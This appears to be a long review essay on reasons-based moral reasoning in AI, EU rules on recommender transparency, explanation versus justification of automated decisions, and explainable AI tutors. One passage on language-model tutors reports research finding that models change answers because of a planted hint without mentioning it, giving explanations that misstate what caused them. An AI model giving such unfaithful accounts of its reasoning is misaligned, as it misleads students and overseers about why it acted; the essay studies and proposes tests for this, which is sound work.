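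GRACE is still at an early stage. Jahn and colleagues work through the therapist example on paper and cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are building a full version and plan to measure how much the moral rules reduce performance, how reliably the system follows them, and how well it learns from real supervisors.

### Whether a reward can be a reason

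Many researchers use reinforcement learning to try to make AI systems behave morally. Knoks and Slavkovik ask whether its numerical rewards could count as reasons. A positive reward for an action might be a reason to do it, and a negative reward a reason not to.

They see two problems with this reading. First, an action usually has several reasons for and against it, but the standard method gives it a single reward, which can't show which reasons produced it. Giving a student the answer, for example, may calm her down and let her get some sleep, but it deprives her of practice. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, that can't always be added together as numbers can. TutorRL's reward has both problems, because it subtracts a penalty for bad teaching from the student's solve rate.

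One alternative is to give each value its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that does this and ranks the values in a fixed order. It maximises the highest value first and uses lower ones only to choose among options that tie on the higher ones. Separate rewards allow for different kinds of reason, but the fixed order is a problem when the relative importance of the values depends on the situation.

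If a system ranks values strictly, even a tiny gain in the highest value outweighs any gain in a lower one. A system that ranks a child's welfare above keeping promises would rightly miss a promised dinner to save a drowning child. But it would also leave a friend waiting for a promised lift to hospital so that a child could have five more minutes on the swings.

A weighted sum can avoid this mistake because it counts the size of each gain. But it brings back the fixed exchange rate of engagement ranking, at which enough kept dinner dates would outweigh a child's life. GRACE's priorities can fail in the same way as the fixed order, as the case of the patient without a coat showed. Horty's fuller logic can avoid this because it also allows rules that set priorities. One such rule could rank promises above a child's welfare when the child would lose only a little fun.

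Despite these problems, a system trained by reward could in principle favour the right action each time, because a designer can make the reward depend on every detail of a situation. But it is difficult to justify the system's choices or correct its mistakes. Knoks and Slavkovik note that its choices have no real justification beyond having maximised the reward.

### Where the reasons come from

Someone has to write GRACE's rules or teach them to it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, says that designers of such systems often have to write the norms by hand, and that finding the exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions, can be even harder. Teaching by correction spreads out the work, but the system learns only after a mistake, which in Jahn and colleagues' example means that the first patient gets no help.

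Delphi's designers avoided written principles partly because they thought that hand-written rules break down when real situations vary, and that scientists shouldn't impose their own moral principles on everyone else. The second concern applies to GRACE too, because the advisor has the final say. Still, an advisor's rule is easier to challenge than a pattern in 1.7 million judgements, since critics can read it and find out who added it.

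Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts the reasons for suspending or restoring a norm. This could save a lot of work, but if the algorithm learns from people's past decisions, it may extract reasons that fit their prejudices. Someone would still have to decide which reasons were good.

### Recognising the relevant facts

Even a perfect set of rules can lead to the wrong decision if the system gets the facts wrong. GRACE's logic can use "the patient is at risk" only after some other component, probably a language model, has identified the risk in what the patient wrote. If that component misclassifies a threat as a joke, the reporting rule won't apply.

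Kilov and colleagues tested how well six language models could identify the morally relevant features of a situation. In their first experiment, the models and ordinary people answered questions about 12 published cases, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. The raters judged every model at least as good as the ordinary people. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. The raters judged three of the six models significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the morally relevant features.

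The estimates for one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, imply that raters would prefer its list of relevant features to an ordinary person's about 53 percent of the time in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second. The researchers used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model. That favoured people in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the reversal. Writing style may have influenced the raters, who rated professional philosophers no higher than ordinary people. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

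GRACE's design doesn't prevent such errors, but it makes them easier to locate. If a record shows that the system failed to recognise a risk, its designers know to improve recognition. If the system recognised the risk but stayed silent, they know to check the rules. They would struggle to tell these failures apart in a system trained only on rewards.

### Whether reasons keep their force

Jahn and colleagues assume that what counts as a reason typically stays the same from one context to another. Harm, for example, counts against an action in both therapy and transport. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, hold instead that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The fact that a joke will make people laugh is usually a reason to tell it, but if they would be laughing at a classmate's stammer, their laughter is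 part of what makes the joke cruel.

This goes further than the point about relative importance. The promise to the friend was still a reason, though a stronger one outweighed it. On the particularist view, the laughter at the stammer counts against the joke, rather than being an outweighed reason in its favor.

A designer can add a rule that laughter no longer counts as a reason when it is at someone's expense. A particularist will reply that such exceptions never end, since affectionate teasing between friends is an exception to this one. After enough revisions, each rule might describe little more than the cases that produced it.

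The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to write down all of morality, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much a system has to cover. Teachers can probably list the common exceptions for a tutor that helps twelve-year-olds with fractions, and correct the tutor when they meet a new one. A social media feed includes jokes, grief, politics and advertising from millions of people, so its designers would meet unexpected exceptions far more often.

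### What a tutor or a feed would need

A tutor built this way would need to recognise facts such as whether a student has tried the problem, has asked to work alone or is about to give up. It would also need rules linking those facts to kinds of help. Teachers already give corrections with the three parts GRACE requires: what the tutor did, what it should have done and why. For example, the TutorMoments teacher gave all three when objecting to step-by-step help for a student who hadn't wanted any.

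The designers would have to test whether a correction made for one student improves the tutor's decisions about others. They would also need a way to settle disagreements between teachers, though the teachers could at least see whether they disagreed about the facts, the rules or the priorities.

A feed would need scores as well as rules, because rules that permit or forbid posts don't rank the hundreds they permit. Suppose one rule gives a prominent place to news of local decisions that residents can still influence. A report on a plan to close a school would qualify until the consultation ended, and the feed would then rank it like any other post.

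Such posts would be hard to recognise at this scale. Suppose 17 of 1,700 candidate posts concern an open local decision. A classifier that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would pick out about 15 correct posts and 34 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the posts in the prominent place wouldn't belong there.

The platform would also have to decide who may correct the rules. Readers could report irrelevant posts, but they might not notice what was missing, and the people with the most at stake, such as disabled tenants facing discrimination, might not use the platform. Under GRACE's design, the recommender would decide any conflict between moral reasons that nobody had ranked. If its goal were engagement, it would use engagement to decide the cases in which those reasons were hardest to weigh.

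## What European law makes platforms explain

A designer can write reasons for software to apply without ever showing them to the people affected. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to tell users something about how they rank content.

### What the law requires

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must describe the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, give "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters", and list any options for changing them. If users have a choice of rankings, they must be able to switch at any time through a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the screen where the ranking appears.

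Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that has filed a complaint about YouTube under both articles, explains that such an option can't use the user's personal data, such as their online behaviour, to choose or order content. A chronological feed can qualify. A list of the country's most-liked posts presumably could too, although it would still rank posts by engagement.

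Article 27's duty to give reasons comes closest to making platforms discuss values, but it doesn't specify what kind of reason they must give. A platform that counts replies for more than likes could explain this as an engineering choice, because replies better predict whether someone will return tomorrow, or defend it on the grounds that discussion helps people test what they read.

The article also concerns the system as a whole, so it doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of why one post was ranked fortieth. Article 17 requires an individual statement of reasons when a platform restricts a post or an account under the law or its own rules. It doesn't cover a post that ranks low because the model predicted few replies.

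### How courts and regulators have applied it

In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the dispute. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but returned people to the profiled one when they moved to another section or reopened the app. The court reasoned that someone who opens another section hasn't decided to change feeds, and that having to choose again every time wears people down. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices and make the option easier to find.

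Meta made the changes for most users in January 2026. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The orders are provisional because Bits of Freedom brought the case in urgent summary proceedings. Meta still denies that it broke the law and plans to argue this in full proceedings. In May it also took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

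Bits of Freedom had complained that the feed without profiling lacked useful functions, but it hadn't asked for an order about this, so the judges didn't rule on it. A choice can therefore be easy to find and keep even though one option is inconvenient. Fabbri adds that nobody knows how many people would use better controls, a doubt that also applies to value sliders. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, invited bids for research that would cover this question.

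By July 2026, according to Fabbri, the Commission had issued no official interpretation of the rule on accessible choices. It has, however, addressed the transparency of recommenders with individual platforms. The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists recommender transparency among the reasons for proceedings against Shein, an online shop. *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act* (Chapman, 2025) reports that the Chinese marketplace AliExpress accepted binding commitments on it in June 2025. The Commission fined AliExpress a year later, but the fine concerned illegal products, according to Fortune (2026).

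The Dutch courts didn't have to decide whether a platform had given adequate reasons for its ranking. That is much harder to judge than whether a setting persists, which a judge can check by closing the app and reopening it.

### What X's published weights reveal

X is a good test of how much disclosure can achieve because it publishes much of its code and also its numerical weights, which Article 27 doesn't mention. A user can learn from the August 2026 weights that X gives a predicted reply 5 points, down from 13.5. That is more informative than Meta's statement that Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals.

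The weights don't show why X lowered the one for replies to 5. Its staff may have noticed that people often reply to posts they object to, which would give X a reason to distrust replies. Or a test may have shown that a lower weight brought more people back the next day, in which case X would have a reason to raise the weight again as soon as a test showed that a higher one worked better.

Users also can't work out from the weights why they saw a particular post, because that depends on the probabilities the model predicted for them. They can't tell what X's "slop" tag covers either, because it is undefined.

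### One ranking, accounted for in three ways

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a philosophical distinction between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. Mood or intuition may influence judges, but their judgments have to rest on facts and law, and nobody expects them to publish a record of their brain activity. Górski thinks technical explanations of AI often resemble such a record. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that being 55 contributed 40 percent to the decision. The applicant knows what affected the score, but not why the bank is allowed to consider age.

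The same distinction came up in interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design in *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025). One expert said that describing how a system works doesn't show that its decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

In the opening example, when a reply was worth 10 points, the angry claim about the mayor scored 0.70 and ranked first, above the photograph of a repaired playground, which scored 0.60. If the neighbour who took the photograph asks why it ranked lower, the platform could give the cause, a counterfactual (how the result would have differed if something had been different) or a justification.

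| Type of answer | What the neighbour would read |
|---|---|
| Cause | We predicted a 5 percent chance of a reply to the claim and a 2 percent chance of a reply to your photograph. A reply earns 10 points, so the claim scored higher. |
| Counterfactual | Your photograph would have come first if we had predicted more than a 3 percent chance of a reply to it. |
| Justification | Residents should hear accusations against the people who govern them. We favour posts that are likely to get replies because discussion helps readers find out whether such claims are true. |

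The causal answer is accurate, but the neighbour can dispute little in it except the forecast. The neighbour could learn from the counterfactual what to do next time, such as adding a question or starting an argument. A loan applicant who follows similar advice and pays off a debt may become a safer borrower, but the neighbour would only learn to provoke comments, as publishers did on Facebook.

The justification can be challenged on its merits. The neighbour might reply that most of the comments are insults, which don't help anyone discover the truth. If an inquiry has already cleared the mayor, the accusation no longer deserves much attention.

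But the justification is also misleading. The formula did not take into account whether the post accused an official or whether the replies tested anything, and it would have promoted a quarrel about a pop star in the same way. The company actually decided to give 10 points to any reply to any post, and an honest justification would have to defend that decision, which is much harder.

### Why anyone might be owed reasons

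The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy (discussed in Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). She argues that people need to understand the rules that institutions apply to them to plan their lives and challenge wrong decisions. She uses the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. A lawsuit argued that hiring software had relied on personality tests that were irrelevant to the jobs and screened out people with certain mental illnesses. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that the disorder hadn't affected his work, but they could help him only if he knew that the test had counted against him.

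Huang and Grote also report the main objections to such a right. Human institutions rarely explain themselves as fully, so a strict right might hold software to a higher standard. Many people lack the statistical knowledge to use the explanations. Some critics would rather have independent bodies check that models are safe, much as regulators check medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this would leave individuals with no part in defending their own interests.

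Vredenburgh's argument is weaker for a feed than for a job application, because one badly placed photograph does little harm. But a charity may depend on a feed to reach donors, and a town may miss its chance to oppose a school closure because thousands of people each saw too little council news. No single resident of that town has much of a complaint. The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study thought that people acting together were better placed to challenge a whole system, whereas individual complaints mostly serve individual interests.

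According to Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, the computer scientists Henin and Le Métayer argue that explaining automated decisions isn't enough to make them legitimate. The decisions also need to be justifiable and contestable, meaning that the people affected can challenge them and have them reconsidered. Henin and Le Métayer designed a tool, Algocate, that produces evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms.

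Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, accept the idea but think the tool is hard to use in practice, because it needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. GRACE had similar trouble with conflicts that nobody had ranked.

### Why counterfactuals are weak grounds for a challenge

Counterfactuals have become a standard way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. They are easy to produce, they don't reveal a model's inner workings, and most people understand them. According to both 2026 papers, counterfactuals are poor at helping people contest decisions, though researchers often list this as another benefit.

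Freiesleben and colleagues ask what follows when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved someone almost identical. If the two deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but the applicant hasn't shown that it's the rejection. The two may also deserve different answers, as when one is 18 and can sign a loan contract and the other is 17 and can't.

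Explanations based on features support even weaker conclusions. A popular method called LIME tests a model on cases similar to the applicant's and fits a simple formula to the results to show which features raise or lower the score. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, which seems backwards. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a conflict with expectations means the model's estimated probability is wrong for some similar case. The estimate for this applicant may still be right, or not wrong enough to change the decision. Since most models are wrong somewhere, a bank has little reason to reverse a decision on this evidence.

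Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They count information as useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Some counterfactuals easily meet this standard, such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." But many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and a company that would rather not be challenged can choose a harmless one instead, such as "If you had had another year of experience, you would have been hired." Huang and Grote call this explanation hacking, a term they take from other researchers.

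A company can't easily solve the problem by providing every relevant counterfactual. A model might reject an applicant who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of the applicant's own race. To detect this, someone has to test race and sex together as well as separately. Two features that the model shouldn't use give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

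Other mistakes don't involve forbidden features. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because its record of her debts is wrong. A counterfactual about her debts might reveal the error, but one about her savings wouldn't. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler.

### What evidence would serve better

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The most straightforward is evidence that the data was incorrect. People should be able to see what the system recorded about them and find out what the decision would have been with the correct information.

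Sometimes the data is accurate but leaves out something important. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes or earlier drafts. The software's data may have justified the flag, but the school now has more evidence.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and models that perform equally well overall can disagree about one person. Suppose a school's developers could have ended up with any of 100 equally good cheating detectors, of which 70 would flag the student's essay and 30 would clear it. Whether or not the evidence supports flagging the essay, at least 30 of the detectors are wrong, so a detector picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of misjudging the evidence. This assumes that the data is accurate and that the school has no good reason to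 prefer the detector it chose.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to such evidence under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that lets them contest certain fully automated decisions. They concede that training extra models and answering every submission could be expensive.

Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked whether a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview. The limit is needed because unlimited questions could reveal other people's data or let someone copy the model. Huang and Grote also take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would help people decide what to ask.

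These proposals suit loans and exams better than feeds. A student either cheated or didn't, and both the school and the student want the decision to match the facts. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave the decision maker's principles unchallenged. A feed's forecasts can be checked in the same way, so a user could point out that the system has recorded the wrong home town. But there is no fact about how many likes a reply is worth. If the neighbour objects that a reply shouldn't earn 10 points, even a perfect forecast doesn't answer the objection, and the neighbour needs the company's reasons for the weight.

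### The case against full justification

Companies often object that people will exploit whatever they disclose. Huang and Grote accept that people who understand a system can adjust their behaviour to suit it, and that the already privileged are best placed to do so. Schmude and colleagues' experts also worried about this, and one predicted that institutions that explained themselves properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation".

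This is a better argument for keeping weights secret than for keeping reasons secret. Political parties learned what Facebook rewarded without seeing the formula. If a platform announces that it favours news of local decisions while residents can still influence them, a publisher can respond by covering more such decisions. Some publishers will disguise other stories as local news, but they could do that with any rule they guessed.

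Length is another problem, because few people read terms and conditions, and a full defence of thousands of signals would be too long for anyone to use. A platform could give users a short version and auditors a long one. Under the act, as published by the Council of the EU, the largest platforms must already pay for an independent audit each year. They must also assess risks, such as those to elections and mental health, and how their recommenders affect them. But the auditors check whether a platform has met its legal obligations, not whether a reply deserves its points.

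The most serious objection is that a company can decide first and find respectable reasons later. The objection applies to Górski's comparison with judges, because the reasons given in a judgment may not be the ones that moved the judge. Facebook's staff were already thinking about public defence when they consulted the communications team about the weight of the angry reaction.

Brandes explains that under American administrative law, courts judge a government agency's action by the grounds it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but can't add new ones. A platform could follow the same rule by recording its reasons whenever it changes a weight.

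Requiring platforms to record their reasons doesn't guarantee that the reasons are useful. Brandes examined 25 of the statements that platforms submit to a public EU database when they restrict content. The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the statements contained no text explaining this. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The exact share means little because a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking its work, and nearly all of them came from a single day. The statements sent to users may also contain more information than the public ones.

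Recorded reasons can also be false. Brandes wrote a deliberately untrue record of an invented decision, and it passed all four automated checks he had designed. Only comparing it with records the decision maker hadn't written could have exposed it.

When X cut the reply weight, it could have published a dated sentence giving the reason. That sentence would have been short enough to read and would have revealed little beyond the published weights. To check whether the stated reason was true, an auditor would need to see the tests and messages from the weeks before the change.

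## A tutor that explains its hints

A student can ask an AI tutor why it gave a hint, much as the neighbour could ask why the photograph ranked lower. The tutor's answer may also affect how much the student learns. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) reports an early controlled test of this with university students.

Their tutor, the ACSP applet, teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which require finding values that meet several conditions at once. One example is scheduling classes so that no teacher has two at the same hour. The algorithm repeatedly removes values that can't meet a condition. Students can run it one step at a time, let it run automatically, undo steps or reset the problem.

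### From clicks to a hint

The applet tracks how a student uses these buttons to predict how much the student is learning. Its designers started with records of 110 earlier students. Software sorted the students into two groups that used the applet differently and learned different amounts. It then extracted rules describing each group's typical behavior, 4 for the higher-learning group and 15 for the lower-learning group. For example, frequent resetting is typical of the lower-learning group. Each rule has a weight that reflects how well it distinguishes the groups.

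After every click, the applet calculates a score for the higher-learning rules and another for the lower-learning rules. Each score is the weight of the rules that match the student's behaviour divided by the total weight of the rules in that group. In one example, a student matches none of the higher-learning rules but matches lower-learning rules worth 432 out of 1,383. The scores are 0 and 0.31, so the applet predicts low learning. It then ranks the hints by the weights of the matching rules. "Reset less often" scores 98, "use the automatic mode less" 87 and "pause longer after each step" 18, so the student gets the hint about resetting.

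These rules are based on correlations. Students who reset a lot learned less, but they may have reset because they were confused, in which case resetting less wouldn't help. In an earlier trial with two groups of 19, students learned more with the hints than without them. That result supports the hints as a set, but not each individual rule.

A button under each hint opens up to six pages of explanation. Three cover why the student got the hint, why the applet predicted low learning, and why it uses these rules. The other three show calculations like the ones above.

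### What the explanations changed

Of the 72 students in the study, 25 never received a hint because the applet classed them as not needing one. Of the rest, 30 could open explanations and 17, the control group, couldn't. Six of the 30 never opened one, and Conati and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The remaining 24 found the hints more helpful than the control group did, trusted the applet more to give appropriate hints and were keener to have hints again, but they didn't report a significantly better understanding of why they received hints. The two groups learned about the same amount, with the 24 achieving 49 percent of the possible improvement on a test and the control group 45 percent.

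Leaving out the six probably made the ratings look better. One of them wrote that the hint hadn't seemed useful, so the explanation wouldn't be either. The control group presumably included people with the same opinion, and their ratings still counted. The learning result is inconclusive because, with 41 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, much larger than the effects in the classroom trials. The rise in trust is a mixed result, because students who trust a tutor more without understanding it better may also follow its bad hints.

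Students' responses to the explanations seemed to depend on personality. Students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, spent longer looking at the explanations. Less conscientious students learned more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students learned less. Conati and colleagues suggest that less conscientious students need more motivation to follow a hint. But they tested 11 traits one at a time, so even if none affected learning, the chance that at least one would reach significance is about 43 percent, assuming independent tests.

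*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) followed this up with students who scored low on both traits. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. The other 16 had to click for it, and 9 never did. The first group achieved about 70 percent of the possible improvement, compared with about 20 percent for the second, and reported a better general understanding of why they got hints. The gap in improvement was 2.9 standard deviations, which is hard to believe for explanations that students looked at for an average of 34 seconds per hint, so the study needs repeating with more people.

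Pyrenees, a tutor that teaches probability, gives a different kind of explanation. Before most problems, students choose whether to solve the problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked solution. Pyrenees sometimes recommends a different choice. In *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned computer science students to three versions of the tutor and analysed results for 144 of them.

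| Version | Score before | Score after, on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with reasons | 73.1% | 81.4% |
| Recommendations without reasons | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| No recommendations | 75.3% | 76.3% |

Students who read reasons with their recommendations gained significantly more than students who received recommendations alone or none at all. Recommendations alone did no better than none. When the test included harder questions, the advantage over the group without recommendations was no longer significant. No group received an extra sentence that gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the reasons themselves helped or just the added attention.

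The reasons varied with the student's predicted attitude. A student who wanted to see a worked solution might read that solving the problem alone would "reinforce your knowledge". A student who seemed to be in a hurry might get the same recommendation but read that the difficulty was "just right for you" and that they would learn more efficiently. The recommendation came from expert rules or from reinforcement learning on 1,148 students' records. The software picked the message using the student's choice, the recommendation and the predicted attitude, but not the problem's difficulty, so a student could read that the difficulty was right whether or not it had affected the recommendation.

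A teacher may also give two students different reasons for the same exercise, and both reasons can be true. This misleads a student if the reason is false for them, or if the teacher would have recommended the exercise anyway and made up the reason to persuade them.

### Disputing the tutor's estimate

An open learner model shows students the tutor's estimate of what they know. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) describes one in a tutor for database design. Each concept has a bar, with green for correct knowledge, red for incorrect knowledge and white for material the student hasn't covered.

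Research on open learner models is mostly favourable, but it gives little idea of how much they help. *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón et al., 2026) reviews 26 studies and finds reports of better self-awareness, motivation and autonomy. It doesn't combine the results statistically, so it gives no average effect.

*AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes an algebra tutor that asks students to rate their own skills before they see its estimate. Two classroom experiments tested the tutor with 302 students in total, aged about 12 to 14. In the first, students who rated themselves and saw the estimate learned more. In the second, larger experiment, they learned more only if they also had a say in which problem came next, so an estimate is probably more useful to students who can act on it.

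Some systems let students edit the estimate of what they know, but Thomson and Mitrovic point out that students often over- or underestimate their knowledge. In their own tutor, a student who disagrees with a bar instead clicks on it and gets a question about the concept. A right answer raises the estimate, and repeated wrong answers lower it.

Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tried negotiation with 25 children aged 10 and 11. Their system kept two scores from 0 to 1 for each of six science topics, one for the child's confidence and one for the system's estimate. It displayed both as low, moderate, good or high. After each answer, it updated its estimate with this formula:

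new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × result

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much the latest answer counts. Suppose α is 0.4 and a child's estimate for evaporation is 0.20, which counts as low. One right answer raises it to 0.52 and a second to 0.71, which counts as good. In one of the recorded conversations, a child who had got three out of four questions wrong asked for more, answered two correctly and moved from low to good. The child then raised their own rating to match.

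At first, the children and the system disagreed about an average of 3.9 of the six topics. Disagreements fell by 1.5 among children who could only look at the estimates, and by 3.2 among those who could also discuss them with a chatbot. Kerly and Bull treat this as better self-assessment, but they measured accuracy by agreement with the system, which is itself a proxy. When a child disagreed, the first option the chatbot offered was to change their belief to match the system's estimate, so some children may have just given in. A separate test marked by a teacher could show whether the children had become better judges of their knowledge.

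For *MetaCQ*, Wang and Huang (2025) built a more recent system around an electronic textbook and ChatGPT. It has a similar limit, since students can argue for a new practice test but can't change the estimate themselves. The limit may help students trust the estimate. Conati and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they couldn't change its assessment.

This kind of negotiation lets students contest a mistake, and it is much quicker than an appeal against a bank. But it covers only how much the student knows. A child can use the extra questions to show that she understands evaporation, but not to argue that she has practised it enough and would learn more from an experiment.

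### When the tutor is a language model

Many tutors built on language models have no learner model to show the student. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, 2026) describes a system that maps subtopics and the order in which they depend on one another, then decides which to teach next and for how long. A student could see from such a map that fractions come before probability because probability uses them.

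*AdaTutor* (2026) chooses among six named teaching strategies rather than following them in a fixed sequence. A designer could display the chosen strategy beside each reply. The student would then know what kind of help they were getting, but not why the tutor had chosen it.

Language models can also explain a hint when a student asks, and the explanation will usually sound sensible even if it doesn't accurately describe what produced the hint. For example, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes generating several possible replies for each point in a lesson, scoring them by how likely a simulated student was to answer correctly and how well they met a teaching rubric, and training a small model to prefer the high-scoring replies. If a student asked this tutor why it had given a particular hint, it might answer that it wanted her to think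 for herself. A more accurate answer would be that training had favoured replies likely to get a correct response and a good rubric score.

Researchers test for such mismatches by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with a hint that points to a randomly chosen answer. Earlier work had found that models often switch to that answer without mentioning the hint. One measure is how often the explanation mentions the hint when the hint changed the model's answer. Another is whether a second system makes more accurate predictions when it can read the explanation as well as the answer.

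These experiments didn't involve tutoring, but the method would suit it. Researchers could take 100 saved lessons and add a note that the student is in the top maths set. Suppose the note makes the tutor replace a full explanation with a brief hint in 40 lessons, but the tutor mentions the note in only 10 of them when giving its reason. In the other 30, the reason students got would leave out the note. A student who had just moved up to the top set and was struggling wouldn't know what to correct.

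### Justifying the decision to hold back

Most of these explanations give a diagnosis. The ACSP applet shows a student that she resets too often and matches the lower-learning group, and Kerly and Bull's chatbot tells a child that he got three out of four questions wrong. Conati and colleagues note that only one sentence in their interface states a purpose, to help students use the applet to their full potential. That sentence doesn't explain why resetting less would help anyone learn. Pyrenees comes closer to a justification because it gives a benefit for each recommendation, but its messages are too general to give a student much to dispute.

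A tutor that withholds a step in a fractions problem could give a fuller justification:

> I'm not going to show you the next step yet. You found the common denominator yourself in the last two problems, so I think you can do it here, and you won't have hints in Friday's test. If you tell me you had help with those two, or that you've had enough for tonight, I'll show you a similar example.

The student can challenge the facts by replying that her brother solved the last two problems. She can also challenge the priorities, for instance by saying that she has moved to another class and won't be taking Friday's test. The message is honest only if such replies could change what the tutor does. Developers could check this by removing the two solved problems from a saved conversation and rerunning it. If the tutor held back just as often, those problems probably had little to do with its decision.

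A trial would be needed to show whether the message helps students. All students should get the same hints and be randomly assigned to groups that differ only in the accompanying message. One group would get no message, another a diagnosis such as "You seem unsure of this step", and another the justification. A fourth group, which the Pyrenees experiment lacked, would get a friendly message of the same length that gives no reason. The main outcome should be the score on a test taken without the tutor several weeks later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 students in each, roughly ten times as many as Conati and colleagues compared in total.

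Researchers should also check whether students can tell a good reason from a bad one. In a short separate session, the tutor could give some students a false reason by crediting them with problems it had solved for them. The researchers could count how many students object, then tell them about the deception. If students accept the false reason as readily as the true one, the justification has made them more compliant without helping them judge the advice.

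Some students will understand the reason, accept the facts and still want the answer. An adult learning for pleasure can reasonably expect to get it. If the student is a twelve-year-old doing homework, her teacher may have good grounds to withhold it. The tutor should then tell her that the rule is her teacher's, so that she knows whom to ask.
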